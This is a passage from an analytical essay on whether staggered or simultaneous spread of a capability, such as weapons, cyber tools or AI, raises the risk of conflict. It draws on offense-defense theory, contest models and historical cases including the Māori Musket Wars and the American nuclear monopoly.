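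Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own view. Mavericks who defied their contemporaries seem to have brought about much progress, and *The Progressive* was acting in a long tradition of exposing official secrets. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against discouraging mavericks. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little excess boldness did them good.

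Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often limit the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should normally pass it on despite signs of possible side effects, because later trials will look for them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. These distinctions seem a better guide than a general rule for or against acting alone, and they give reason for caution about powerful capabilities that spread faster than governments can regulate them.

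### Counting actor-years

Where threats do not work, counting actor-years gives a simple comparison between actors gaining a capability all at once and one at a time. Actor-years are the sum of the years each actor holds the capability. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whether through malice, error or misplaced confidence. If ten actors gain the capability at once and keep it for ten years, there are 100 actor-years, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one actor gains it at the start of each of those ten years, there are 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 actor-years, and the chance is about 42%. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

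The staggered order is safer here only because the actors hold the capability for less time. If all ten received it together after four and a half years, the total would also be 55 actor-years, with the same 42% risk. The advantage also shrinks over time, because the yearly risk is the same in both cases once everyone has the capability. After thirty years, the total risk is 92% with the staggered order and 95% without it. A delay therefore helps little unless someone uses it to make the capability safer.

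The result also changes with the assumptions. All the following cases cover ten years.

| Assumption | All ten at once | One added each year |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor has an independent 1% yearly risk | 63% | 42% |
| All actors share a single 1% yearly risk | 10% | 10% |
| Every actor's yearly risk is 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal odds, and nobody knows which | 47% | 35% |
| Better defences cut each actor's risk by a fifth every year | 36% | 16% |
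| Nine actors have a 0.1% risk and one has 9.1%, and the risky one comes last | 65% | 14% |
| The same, but the risky one comes first | 65% | 63% |

When risks are fully shared, as when one hidden flaw would make every actor's system fail at the same moment, the number of actors with the capability makes no difference. Copying is more worrying because, as Bostrom points out, a first attack would make the idea familiar to others who might want to imitate it. This does not change the chance of a first catastrophe, but if everyone is already armed, more actors could cause a second. If nobody knows how dangerous the capability is, arming actors one at a time also gives the others a chance to stop after an early accident, provided it is small enough to survive.

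Improving defences strengthen the case for delay only if they improve during the delay. They might not, if defenders need the capability themselves to find weaknesses or don't take the threat seriously until many others have it. If defences improved by a fifth each year after a joint release but not at all during a staggered one, the joint release would be safer, with a risk of 36% compared with 42%.

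The last two rows suggest that who receives the capability last can matter far more than whether actors receive it at different times. A staggered release can greatly reduce the risk if the developer can tell careful users from reckless ones, but otherwise it may have almost no benefit.

All these figures leave out how actors respond to one another. Assuming a fixed risk per holder is reasonable for accidents and for people who cannot be deterred by threats, but a state that is the only one with a weapon may be more likely to use it than one whose rivals could retaliate. In the original example, joint arrival would be as safe as staggered arrival if it reduced each holder's yearly risk from 1% to 0.55%. Mutual deterrence might achieve that reduction among a few states that can identify one another's attacks, but it could not among thousands of anonymous individuals.

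## Does a capability that everyone gains favour attackers or defenders?

If every rival gets the same weapon, none gains an advantage over the others, but attacking may become easier or harder for all of them. That would change the offense-defense balance. According to offense-defense theory, war becomes more likely when attacking is easy compared with defending.

### What the theory claims

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the theory its best-known form in 1978. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarises Jervis's argument that states compete harder for security and fight more often when technology or geography makes attack cheaper and more effective. Suppose two neighbours want only to be safe. Both can build forts without having to fear each other if forts are cheap and hard to storm. But if the only useful forces can also invade, each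 neighbour's precautions look like preparations for war.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later defined the balance as a ratio of costs, as Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). If a defender has spent $1 million on its forces and an attacker would have to spend $3 million to take its territory, the ratio is 3 to 1. Jervis had counted first-strike advantage as part of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann treat it separately, because a weapon can make conquest expensive and still give an advantage to whoever fires first.

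In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. For example, aggression is more rewarding, and states that feel unsafe try to seize more defensible borders. Easy conquest also strengthens the motives for preventive and preemptive attack. Suppose one state has twice its rival's forces, and a surprise attack by the rival would reverse the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither state can conquer the other, even after a surprise attack. But if it needs only one and a half times, a surprise attack would let the weaker state conquer the stronger one.

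Van Evera finds that beliefs about the balance between attack and defence matter even more than the balance itself, and that attackers have the advantage less often than leaders believe. Before 1914, European governments failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire would help defenders. When several states acquire a weapon that nobody has used in war, they have only such beliefs to guide them.

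### Leading with a weapon and sharing it

Fearon argues that an innovation only one state has mastered changes the balance of power, which is different from the offense-defense balance. Judging whether the weapon itself favours attack or defence means comparing how each would fare if both sides used it as well as they could. Tanks, for example, are said to have favoured attack in the 1930s because Germany used them so well. But Fearon notes that, according to conventional wisdom, defence had the advantage in Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had tanks and knew how to use them.

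When rivals get a weapon one after another, the first to master it may win quickly, and observers may mistake the effect of this head start for evidence that the weapon favours attack. If rivals all get the weapon at the same time and learn to use it equally fast, nobody has a head start, and only the weapon's general effect on attack and defence remains.

### Can anyone tell which weapons favour attack?

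Critics object that most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, covered Egypt's advancing troops in 1973, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel without them. Tanks can also defend. If France had organised its tanks better in 1940, they might have cut off the German breakthrough.

Fearon looks at wars between roughly equal opponents instead of classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. Long wars of attrition indicate that defence had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles indicate that attack did. This is sensible, but it works only after the fighting, too late for anyone deciding whether to hand out a new weapon.

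Another objection is that skill matters more than equipment. Jonathan Shimshoni argued that a creative army can almost always engineer an advantage for itself when it attacks. Stephen Biddle has argued that since about 1900 armies' use of cover, dispersal and cooperation between different kinds of troops has mattered more than their technology. Keir Lieber studied railways, tanks and other innovations and concluded that politics did far more than technology to decide whether states went to war. Fearon replies to Shimshoni that defenders can be creative too, so one army's brilliance is not evidence about attack in general. That reply defends the concept but doesn't make it useful for forecasting, because if skill decides most battles, rivals who receive identical weapons may still end up very unequal.

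### A disputed historical record

In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, Hopf (1991) tested offense-defense theory against the claim that the number of great powers determines stability. He studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, during which the continent went from several great powers to two, a change Fearon dates to 1521. If Kenneth Waltz was right that two powers are safer than several, war should have become rarer, but instability stayed about the same. Hopf attributes this to an offense-defense balance that hardly changed.

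The study is stronger evidence against Waltz than for offense-defense theory. Many other things also stayed the same between the two periods, and any of them could equally explain why the level of war didn't change. Hopf also included leaders' strategic beliefs in the offense-defense balance, which makes it hard to know how much weapons mattered. Manus Midlarsky and Hopf later debated the finding in *Polarity and International Stability*, where Midlarsky tried to explain it by a different relationship between the number of powers and war.

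Fearon's survey of Europe since 1648 partly supports the theory. Neighbouring states have fought each other far more often than distant ones, and the major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons made defence by retaliation possible. But changes in conventional military technology count against it. Wars from 1648 to 1789 were frequent, long and indecisive, which suggests that defence was strong. Between 1815 and 1914, they were rarer, shorter and more decisive.

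He suggests that leaders may avoid war when attack is strong because war is then more of a gamble. A king can fight over a border province without much fear of losing his throne when defence dominates, but when attack dominates, the war may end with a foreign army in his capital. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history gave it as a reason for caution.

Van Evera and Fearon also disagree about the peaceful decades after 1815. Van Evera thinks defence regained its strength because the restored monarchies gave up the mass armies of the French Revolution. He also counts alliances and British efforts to prevent any one state from dominating Europe as part of the balance between attack and defence. Fearon objects that including diplomacy comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. He seems right, and without the diplomacy the evidence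 that an advantage for attackers causes war is thin.

States may be worst off when the offence-defence balance lies between strong defence and very strong attack. In a model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states in this middle range need many weapons to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. They do better when attack is very strong and wars are short and relatively cheap. They do best when defence is strong, since they can deter attack with few arms.

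### When the same gain for everyone changes the odds

Even if a weapon favours neither attack nor defence, a shared gain may alter who would win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas that convert the strengths of two sides, A and B, into A's chance of victory. Economists call them contest success functions. The ratio form is

A's chance = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

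and the difference form is

A's chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B)))

Both m and k measure decisiveness, or how much a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. A side with 20% more strength than its opponent wins about 55% of the time if m is 1 and about 71% of the time if m is 5.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that multiplying both sides' strengths by the same number leaves their chances of winning unchanged in the ratio form, and that adding the same amount to both leaves them unchanged in the difference form. The following example sets m and k to 1.

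| | Strengths of A and B | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new weapon | 1.2 and 1 | 55% | 55% |
| Both become ten times as strong | 12 and 10 | 55% | 88% |
| Both gain 10 units | 11.2 and 11 | 50% | 55% |

A capability that everyone gains equally can leave the odds of victory unchanged, make them more even, or turn a slight advantage into near-certain victory. The gain can be an equal addition, such as twenty missiles for each state, or an equal multiplication, such as a targeting system that makes every existing gun ten times as effective.

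Multiplying both sides' strength by the same factor can give the weaker side a reason to attack before the weapon arrives. In Bas and Coe's model, the danger came from a strong state about to lose its advantage. Suppose that B wins with probability 0.45 today, and that both sides will certainly become ten times as strong in the next period, which lowers B's chance to 0.12 under the difference form. With the same costs and discounting as before, war now is worth 3.5 to B. If B waits, it can get at most the whole stake for one period and a share of 0.22 thereafter, worth about 3 in total. B therefore attacks, even though both sides would have received the same improvement at the same time.

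Which formula is more accurate depends on the conditions of the fighting. Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons stay fully effective. The difference form fits better where the losers can find refuge and the winners grow tired or distracted, so a side that fields no forces may still keep something. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such functions when they wrote, so the calculation for B shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is.

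The formulas also differ on whether rivals can both stay unarmed. Under the ratio form they cannot, because when neither side has any forces, a side that acquires even the smallest force wins everything. Under the difference form, neither side gains by arming first as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/k, measured in the same units as the cost of arms. With k at 0.04, rivals can stay unarmed if the prize is worth up to 100. A technology that makes all arms ten times as effective raises k to 0.4 and lowers the limit to 10.

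The analysis so far does not distinguish attackers from defenders. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that gives the defender's strength extra weight. If a defender with equal forces wins three quarters of the time and m is 1, an attacker needs three times the defender's forces for an even chance of winning. If m is 2, it needs only about 1.7 times as many. A more decisive weapon, represented by a higher m, can therefore reduce the forces needed for conquest even if defenders with equal forces win as often as before.

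### Decisiveness and the number of contenders

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) models rivals who live without a ruler and divide their effort between producing things and fighting over resources. He finds that such a system lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise it breaks down into disorder or gives way to a more organised system, such as a hierarchy.

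Decisiveness (m) matters so much because whoever wins resources can use some of them to fight for more. In a simple version worked out here with the ratio form, suppose one side devotes twice as large a fraction of its resources to fighting as its rival. It ends up with twice the resources of its rival if m is 0.5, and sixteen times if m is 0.8. If m is 1 or above, any lead keeps growing until one side has everything.

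The number of contenders also matters. Suppose they share resources worth 100, and each spends on fighting the fraction that serves it best, given what the others do.

| Contenders | Spent on fighting, m = 0.5 | Income of each | Spent on fighting, m = 0.8 | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33 | 67% | 17 |
| 5 | 44% | 11 | 76% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 47% | 5.3 | 78% | 2.2 |

If each needs an income of 10 to survive, five contenders can coexist at the lower level of decisiveness but only two at the higher one. Income falls mostly because more actors divide the same resources. If each contender instead brought resources worth 50, income at the lower level of decisiveness would fall only from 33 with two contenders to 26 with ten. Giving a capability to more actors is therefore most dangerous when they compete over something fixed, such as land, and when the capability makes small advantages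 decisive.

### Why more of everything may help attackers first

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in many kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of a ground invasion has a front with ten points where the attacker might strike. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its forces at a few points. Each point has room for only one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through.

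| Total force on each side | Defender's force at each point | Attacking force that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first, the attacker can use its larger force to exploit thinly held points. But space is limited, and once the defender holds every point in strength, extra attackers have nowhere to go. A far more detailed 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues gives the same pattern. Van Evera notes that large armies help the attacker only until they can cover an entire frontier, as they did on the Western Front in the First World War.

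The Allied landings in Normandy fit the middle of this range. Deception made the Germans guard many possible landing places, so the Allies could outnumber them on five beaches, although those beaches were already getting congested. Germany might have held all the likely beaches if both sides had had far larger forces, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both forces had been far smaller.

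In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, growing capability on both sides also helps attackers at first and defenders later. The model covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them at random. Attackers can use a flaw only if defenders have missed it. If each side finds 10, attackers can expect to have 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, they can expect 25, the highest number possible when both search equally well. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if both sides find every flaw, attackers have none to use.

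Real software may still be on the rising part of this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches do little to hinder them. If so, better search tools on both sides would help attackers at first. If the tools become able to find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones, they should help defenders.

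Attackers and defenders who use the same tools may find the same flaws, which the defenders can then fix. This advantage of giving everyone the same tool could offset the attackers' early gains, but knowing whether it does requires measuring how much the two sides' findings overlap.

Missile attacks on a ship show that more investment by both sides does not always end up favouring defenders. Suppose both sides fire equal numbers of missiles, each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get past hit the ship. With ten missiles on each side, one hits on average, and with a hundred, ten do, so equal increases can make the ship easier to sink. Defenders probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Yet in Schelling's example, equal growth in missile forces made a country harder to disarm, because more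 weapons were left to retaliate with after a first strike.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms could favour either attackers or defenders. Defensive drones might saturate the air around a target because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but this is far from certain.

### Which side gets the tool first

The software model also lets us compare the two orders of arrival directly. Suppose each side can find 10 of the 100 flaws today, and a new tool raises that number. The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula to show how many usable flaws attackers can expect in this case.

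| Flaws the new tool finds | Only attackers have it | Only defenders have it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 90 | 81 | 1 | 9 |

Defenders do best if they get the tool first, however good it is. If nobody can control who gets it first and either side is equally likely to, whether defenders are better off when both sides get it at once depends on how good the tool is. A modest tool leaves attackers with an average of 13 usable flaws while only one side has it and 16 once both do, so simultaneous arrival is slightly worse for defenders. A very good tool leaves attackers with an average of 41 if one side gets it before the other and 9 if both get it at once. Simultaneous arrival therefore looks better for powerful defensive technologies than for weak ones, provided defenders use them.

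### Equal access is not equal use

Counting usable flaws may understate the danger, because an attacker often needs only one. Suppose each side independently finds 99 of 100 flaws. Attackers can expect fewer than one usable flaw, but there is a 99% chance that they have found the one the defenders missed. Against an attacker who needs only one flaw, even excellent defensive searching helps little until it is complete or the two sides' discoveries overlap.

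The model also treats everyone who wants flaws fixed as one defender who repairs each flaw as soon as it is found. But a company may write a repair within days, while thousands of hospitals, factories and town councils take months to install it. If an organisation has 200 systems and keeps each one secure with 99% probability, independently of the others, there is an 87% chance that at least one is open. An attacker with automated tools can try them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that running another copy of a program often costs very little, but the defenders' work includes testing repairs and shutting down equipment, which is harder to copy.

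Defenders who have time to prepare can close much of this gap. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced AI systems and its spread to a wide range of users. She argued that society should use this time to become more resilient, since the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall quickly and attempts to stop its spread are unlikely to work for long.

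A buffer's value depends on how fast defenders work and on what they cannot fix. Suppose 1,000 systems share a flaw, 100 of them are too old to repair, and owners repair half of the remaining fixable ones each month. If attackers learn of the flaw immediately, they can try all 1,000 systems. With a three-month buffer, they can try about 213, and with a six-month buffer, about 114. Most of the benefit comes in the first few months, and a longer buffer does not protect the 100 systems that cannot be repaired.

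Releasing a tool to everybody on the same day may still work like releasing it to attackers first. If criminals adopt it in a week and most defenders take a year, then for most of that year the situation is closer to one in which only attackers have the tool than to one in which both sides do. AI developers have given some defenders access before the public, partly to give them time to prepare.

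## What happened when weapons reached some rivals before others?

In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Europeans sold muskets from ships at only a few harbours, so some Māori tribes had guns years before others. The fighting that followed, which historians usually call the Musket Wars, took place mostly between 1818 and the mid-1830s.

### How one group got ahead

Ngāpuhi, a northern tribe, lived around the Bay of Islands, which European ships visited more than any other New Zealand port. According to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022), this gave them a near monopoly of the early gun trade. They fought their first battle with muskets at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, and lost badly. Their neighbours Ngāti Whātua ambushed them with traditional weapons while they were reloading. The future Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers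 died. Hongi later became convinced that muskets were useful if an army had enough of them, according to *Hongi Hika* (Ballara, 1990).

The great raids began in 1818. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997) describes one force of 800 men with only 35 muskets. The force relied mainly on the terror that gunfire caused among people who had never experienced it. A Ngāpuhi warrior who joined a raid to Cook Strait in 1819 recalled that his party had four guns. When its marksmen shot the defenders' best fighters off their towers, it was "just like a pigeon falling out of a tree", and the rest were too stunned to resist.

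Visitors estimated that there were about 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands in 1820 and between 1,000 and 2,000 a year later. Hongi had brought back 300 of the later total from a trip to England, where he met King George IV. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* recounts that he traded most of his presents for guns in Sydney on the way home. In 1821 he took about 1,000 guns against Ngāti Pāoa, near present-day Auckland, who had about 100. The Te Arawa tribes reportedly had one gun when he attacked them at Rotorua in 1823.

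The muskets were poor weapons. At the first of these battles, Ngāpuhi had to shoot the opposing chief four times to be sure of killing him. Both Ngāti Pāoa and Te Arawa overcame their fear of the noise, charged and drove the gunmen back. Hongi won only by counterattacking with a traditional wedge formation, from which his men could advance to fire and then withdraw. Ngāpuhi had owned a few muskets for more than a decade before they could win major campaigns with them, so their lead depended on having enough muskets and practice as well as on having muskets at all.

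Ngāpuhi's early victories also helped them stay ahead. A musket cost about ten large pigs or 120 baskets of potatoes at the Bay of Islands in 1827, and Ngāpuhi put captives to work growing crops and preparing flax to pay for more muskets. The raids of 1818 alone brought back some 2,000 captives. Models in which a rival catches up by chance leave out the possibility that the leader can use its lead to widen the gap.

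### How many people died

*The musket-wars period*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia, estimates that the wars killed around 20,000 people, directly or indirectly. The demographers Ian Pool and Tahu Kukutai reach a similar figure in Te Ara's *Taupori Māori*. They suggest that war caused perhaps 700 of the roughly 4,000 deaths a year between 1810 and 1840, or 21,000 war deaths in all.

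These numbers are very uncertain. Chapple (2019), in *250 years after Captain Cook's arrival, we still can't be sure*, finds that estimates of war deaths before 1840 range from 300 to 2,000 a year and rest on no coherent method. Over thirty years, that would be 9,000 to 60,000 deaths. The population size is also uncertain. Most writers assume about 100,000 Māori were alive in 1769, but Chapple thinks there may have been 200,000 or more, which would halve the share who died in the wars. At the high end, Pond, in *Martial arts*, a review of Ron Crosby's history *The Musket Wars*, suggests that possibly a third to a half of the population died.

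Reports of single battles varied just as widely. By some accounts, 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died in 1825 when Hongi avenged Moremonui, but Hongi put the number at 100. Ballara has argued that writers inflated the death toll at Te Tōtara, another of Hongi's victories, from 60 to 1,000. The very high totals are therefore suspect, but even 20,000 deaths would be an enormous loss for such a small population.

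### Prevention, revenge or captives?

Bas and Coe interpret these wars as preventive. In their view, the northern tribes knew that European traders would soon look for customers elsewhere. The tribes attacked while they still had the advantage, because no concession from an unarmed tribe could make up for losing it. This matches case 4 in Bas and Coe's model, where a large and imminent shift in power makes peace impossible.

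The timing fits a preventive motive, but there is little direct evidence that Ngāpuhi had one. Ballara writes that Hongi made no effort to occupy the land of the people he defeated. An attacker trying to keep its rivals unarmed would want to hold the harbours where they might buy guns, or at least keep those rivals permanently weak. The attack on Ngāti Pāoa fits that motive better, since they had traded with European ships for years and were already acquiring muskets. Te Arawa had only one gun and were a much less urgent threat.

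Ballara argues that most of these wars would have happened without muskets, which made old quarrels deadlier but did not create them. War was the customary last resort when groups could not settle an offence peacefully, and Hongi had a duty to avenge his brothers. Long expeditions also predated the musket. Pond cites a force of 10,000 warriors that attacked the Waikato tribes in about 1790.

The historian James Belich and Ballara give potatoes a larger role in the wars than muskets. According to Te Ara, custom required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and captives could grow European potatoes. That freed men to fight for longer, and the surplus fed them on long marches and paid for guns. NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, summarises their argument but leaves open how far European technology caused the wars.

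Crosby puts more weight on the desire for revenge. Taonui, in *A partial history*, objects that Crosby treats "raging" vengefulness as the cause, when unequal access to muskets had intensified existing conflicts and started new ones. In *Taua*, a New Zealand Books review of Ballara's book on Māori warfare, he worries that she may underrate what happens when only one side has the new weapon.

Taonui's position seems closest to the evidence. Custom and old grievances help explain whom a tribe attacked, but tribes had grievances before 1818 too, and neither factor explains why Ngāpuhi began to win so heavily when they did. The simplest additional explanation is that attacking had become easy and profitable. This predatory motive does not require fear of the future. It may also explain why the victims could not buy peace, since they could hardly hand over thousands of their own people as labourers,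 or satisfy a duty of revenge with a share of their land. Bas and Coe's preventive motive may have added urgency, but this explanation doesn't depend on it.

### Why the fighting ended

Ngāpuhi's lead set off an arms race. Other groups at the Bay of Islands armed themselves against Hongi, and the armed northerners then attacked tribes farther south. Some of those tribes fled into other people's territory and fought there, so the violence reached new areas well before guns did. Bentley counts forty major migrations.

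By the late 1820s the southern tribes were catching up and defeated several Ngāpuhi expeditions. Traders shipped 2,120 muskets from Sydney to New Zealand between January and mid-August 1830, and 5,888 in the following year up to early December. Hepburn-Roper counted more than 18,000 in shipping records for the whole of the 1830s. Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa, a powerful tribe farther south, had about one musket for each warrior by 1830, and several of the other large North Island tribes reached that level by 1832. So about 12 to 14 years passed between the first great raids and rough equality among the main contenders.

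Most of the fighting was over by about the same time. Joel Polack, a trader who lived among Māori in the 1830s, thought the spread of guns had helped end it. Because nearly every free man now had a gun, he wrote, people had less to fear from one another and were slower to avenge old grievances. Defenders had also rebuilt their forts to withstand musket fire. Polack describes battles between neighbouring Ngāpuhi groups, all well armed, who fired thousands of rounds from a safe distance and went home after a few casualties. Ngāpuhi had earlier used muskets to devastate tribes that had none. However, these neighbours were relatives and may have held back for reasons other than the guns.

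There are three other explanations for the peace. NZHistory's *End of the wars* stresses exhaustion, because tribal economies could no longer support fighting on this scale and some of the original quarrels had been settled. It also notes that missionaries, whom warring chiefs had long ignored, gained influence as rivals looked for ways to stop without losing face. Some writers credit colonial rule, but Taonui points out that most of the conflict had ended ten years before Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840. British unease about the gun traders was one reason for the annexation.

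Christianity is also unlikely to be the main reason the wars ended, because the worst raids came after the first mission opened in 1814. Exhaustion is harder to separate from parity, since wars between equally armed tribes brought heavier losses and smaller gains. But neither exhaustion nor Christianity stopped two North Island tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from invading the Chatham Islands in 1835 and devastating the Moriori, a people committed to pacifism. Parity probably did the most to end the wars, while exhaustion made leaders more willing to accept peace and missionaries helped them do so.

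### Firearms in Native North America

Guns spread just as unevenly among the Native nations of North America, over a far larger area and a much longer time. According to the historian David Silverman, as summarised by the history website Bunk, the Iroquois League began buying Dutch flintlocks in the 1630s and became the leading military power of the Northeast and Great Lakes. The arms race that followed had reached the Pacific Northwest by the eighteenth century.

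Silverman (2018), in *Shot through with Contradictions*, describes a recurring pattern in which a nation that gained temporary control of a new gun market raided its less well-armed neighbours for captives, hunting grounds and tribute. The raids died down only when the victims had enough guns to fight back. The Musket Wars in New Zealand followed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that Māori custom alone explains them. Bentley notes that guns also led to wars between rival groups in Hawaii, Tahiti, Tonga and Samoa.

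Leaders in North America sometimes tried to preserve their advantage. *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden, 2016) presents Silverman's account of how Native nations threatened gunrunners to keep them from supplying rivals, and how some acted as middlemen between colonial markets and the interior. Guns helped a nation hold hunting grounds and trade routes, which paid for more guns. But no one could control the supply for long, because English, French, Dutch and Spanish traders competed, and colonial governments could not stop their own people from selling arms to the enemy even in wartime.

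The aftermath was less peaceful than in New Zealand. Silverman accepts that equal arms reduced predatory raiding, but he thinks the main lesson is that many people die when everyone is armed. Men tended to die young, and women and children lived in fear of capture. Both can be true because parity can end one-sided conquest while leaving many reasons to fight. Colonial expansion also kept bringing new enemies, and rifles and later repeating guns may have reopened gaps that muskets had closed. Silverman describes a broad pattern over nearly three centuries, so his evidence that a lead encourages raiding is stronger than his evidence on how much safer parity was.

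### Why the American nuclear monopoly ended without a war

In 1945 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, but it did not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union, its main rival, from catching up. In June 1946 President Harry Truman wrote himself a note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Bas and Coe report that historians have found that senior officials in his administration seriously discussed a preventive attack. But the United States had not attacked by the time the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about four years after the first American test.

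One explanation is that war would have been too damaging. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, so Soviet forces could have retaliated against Western Europe. It had too few bombs and aircraft to destroy the many Soviet targets, and it knew too little about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy only that.

This does not explain why the country was so unprepared. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it greatly strengthened its forces in two years. It could have done the same between 1946 and 1948 if its leaders had wanted the option of a preventive war. George Quester and Scott Silverstone, whose work Bas and Coe discuss, therefore emphasise moral objections. An unprovoked attack would probably have killed millions of civilians, and officials doubted that the American public would support one.

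Bas and Coe add a third explanation, that American officials thought they had more time. In the later 1940s, intelligence analysts generally agreed that the Soviet Union would most likely test a bomb by 1953, with a small chance of a test in 1951 or 1952, though some influential analysts expected it much later. Analysts had little information about the Soviet programme, did not know how deeply spies had penetrated the American one, and in some cases believed that the United States had bought up most of the necessary raw material. If the threat was years away, it made sense to put off the war and the expense of preparing for it. The Soviet government therefore had good reason to hide its progress.

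Whether the forecast mattered depends on how costly officials thought a war would be. In case 4 of Bas and Coe's model, the armed state attacks only if it expects its rival to catch up soon, so a forecast can decide between war and peace. But if war costs each side 0.2 per period instead of 0.1, the condition for attack becomes

0.7 + 3.6λ > 1 + 3.6λ

where λ is the rival's chance of catching up in each period. No value of λ satisfies it. With costs that high, the leader stays at peace even if it is certain to lose its monopoly in the next period. These are not estimates for 1945, but they show how a high enough cost would make the mistaken forecast irrelevant.

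Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish between the explanations, because officials might have failed to prepare either if they thought a war too costly or if they thought it could wait. The years after 1949 offer a little more evidence. Bas and Coe date the shift in the balance to the American detection of the Soviet test, but the Soviet Union had not yet deployed a nuclear force. The Americans still had a large lead, they were rearming quickly, and some officials now wanted to be ready for a preventive war, yet the United States did not start one. This suggests that costs and moral objections might have been enough to prevent an attack even if the forecast had been accurate, although the first Soviet bombs had by then made war more dangerous.

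According to Marc Trachtenberg's history, as Bas and Coe report it, Soviet leaders took care not to provoke a war while they lacked the bomb and became more confrontational once they had it. In 1950 they approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South, so avoiding a preventive war did not keep the peace everywhere.

### Did a nuclear programme help cause the 1967 war?

Between 5 and 10 June 1967, Israel defeated Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq. According to Bas and Coe, neither Israel nor Egypt had nuclear weapons when the crisis began, but both had programmes, and Israel's was far more advanced. Both could see from other countries' experience what the weapon would do. A bomb would make up for Israel's small population and territory, so Egypt had reason to act before Israel had one.

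Several historians argue that Israel's nuclear programme affected the 1967 crisis. Shlomo Aronson holds that Israel feared an Egyptian attack on the programme and took Egyptian troop movements into the Sinai desert as preparation for one. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez claim that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the programme, and that it flew reconnaissance missions over Israeli nuclear sites and gave Egypt false information about Israeli war preparations to escalate the crisis. Avner Cohen adds that Israel was afraid of losing American support if it pursued the bomb openly. Feeling isolated, Israel attacked Egypt's air force first.

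Many of these claims are controversial. Bas and Coe name three works that take other views, and say they aim to illustrate the logic of one interpretation, not to settle the dispute. They show that Egypt would have had a motive, but not that it planned to act on it, or that fear for the nuclear programme influenced Israel's leaders more than the armies on Israel's borders did.

Even if the nuclear reading is right, the war does not fit the preventive model well, because Israel, the state that was ahead, attacked first. Egypt had the preventive motive, but Israel acted preemptively because it expected Egypt to strike. The prospect of an unequal gain may have made both states more likely to attack, Egypt because it was losing ground and Israel because it knew Egypt was falling behind. Bas and Coe's model cannot explain Israel's preemption, because neither side in the model gains by attacking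 first.

After the war, Israel did not attack Egypt to protect its nuclear lead. Egypt signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe argue that Israel would have had little reason to attack anyway, because Egypt was short of money and foreign help and was unlikely to get a bomb soon.

### Comparing the gaps

| Case | Length of the gap | Was the spread foreseen? | Cost of attacking | Outcome | Mechanism it supports |
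|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musket Wars | 12 to 14 years from the first great raids to rough parity | Probably, though there is little direct evidence | Low against tribes with few or no guns | Raids, mass captivity and migration, then stalemate | Predation, perhaps hastened by prevention |
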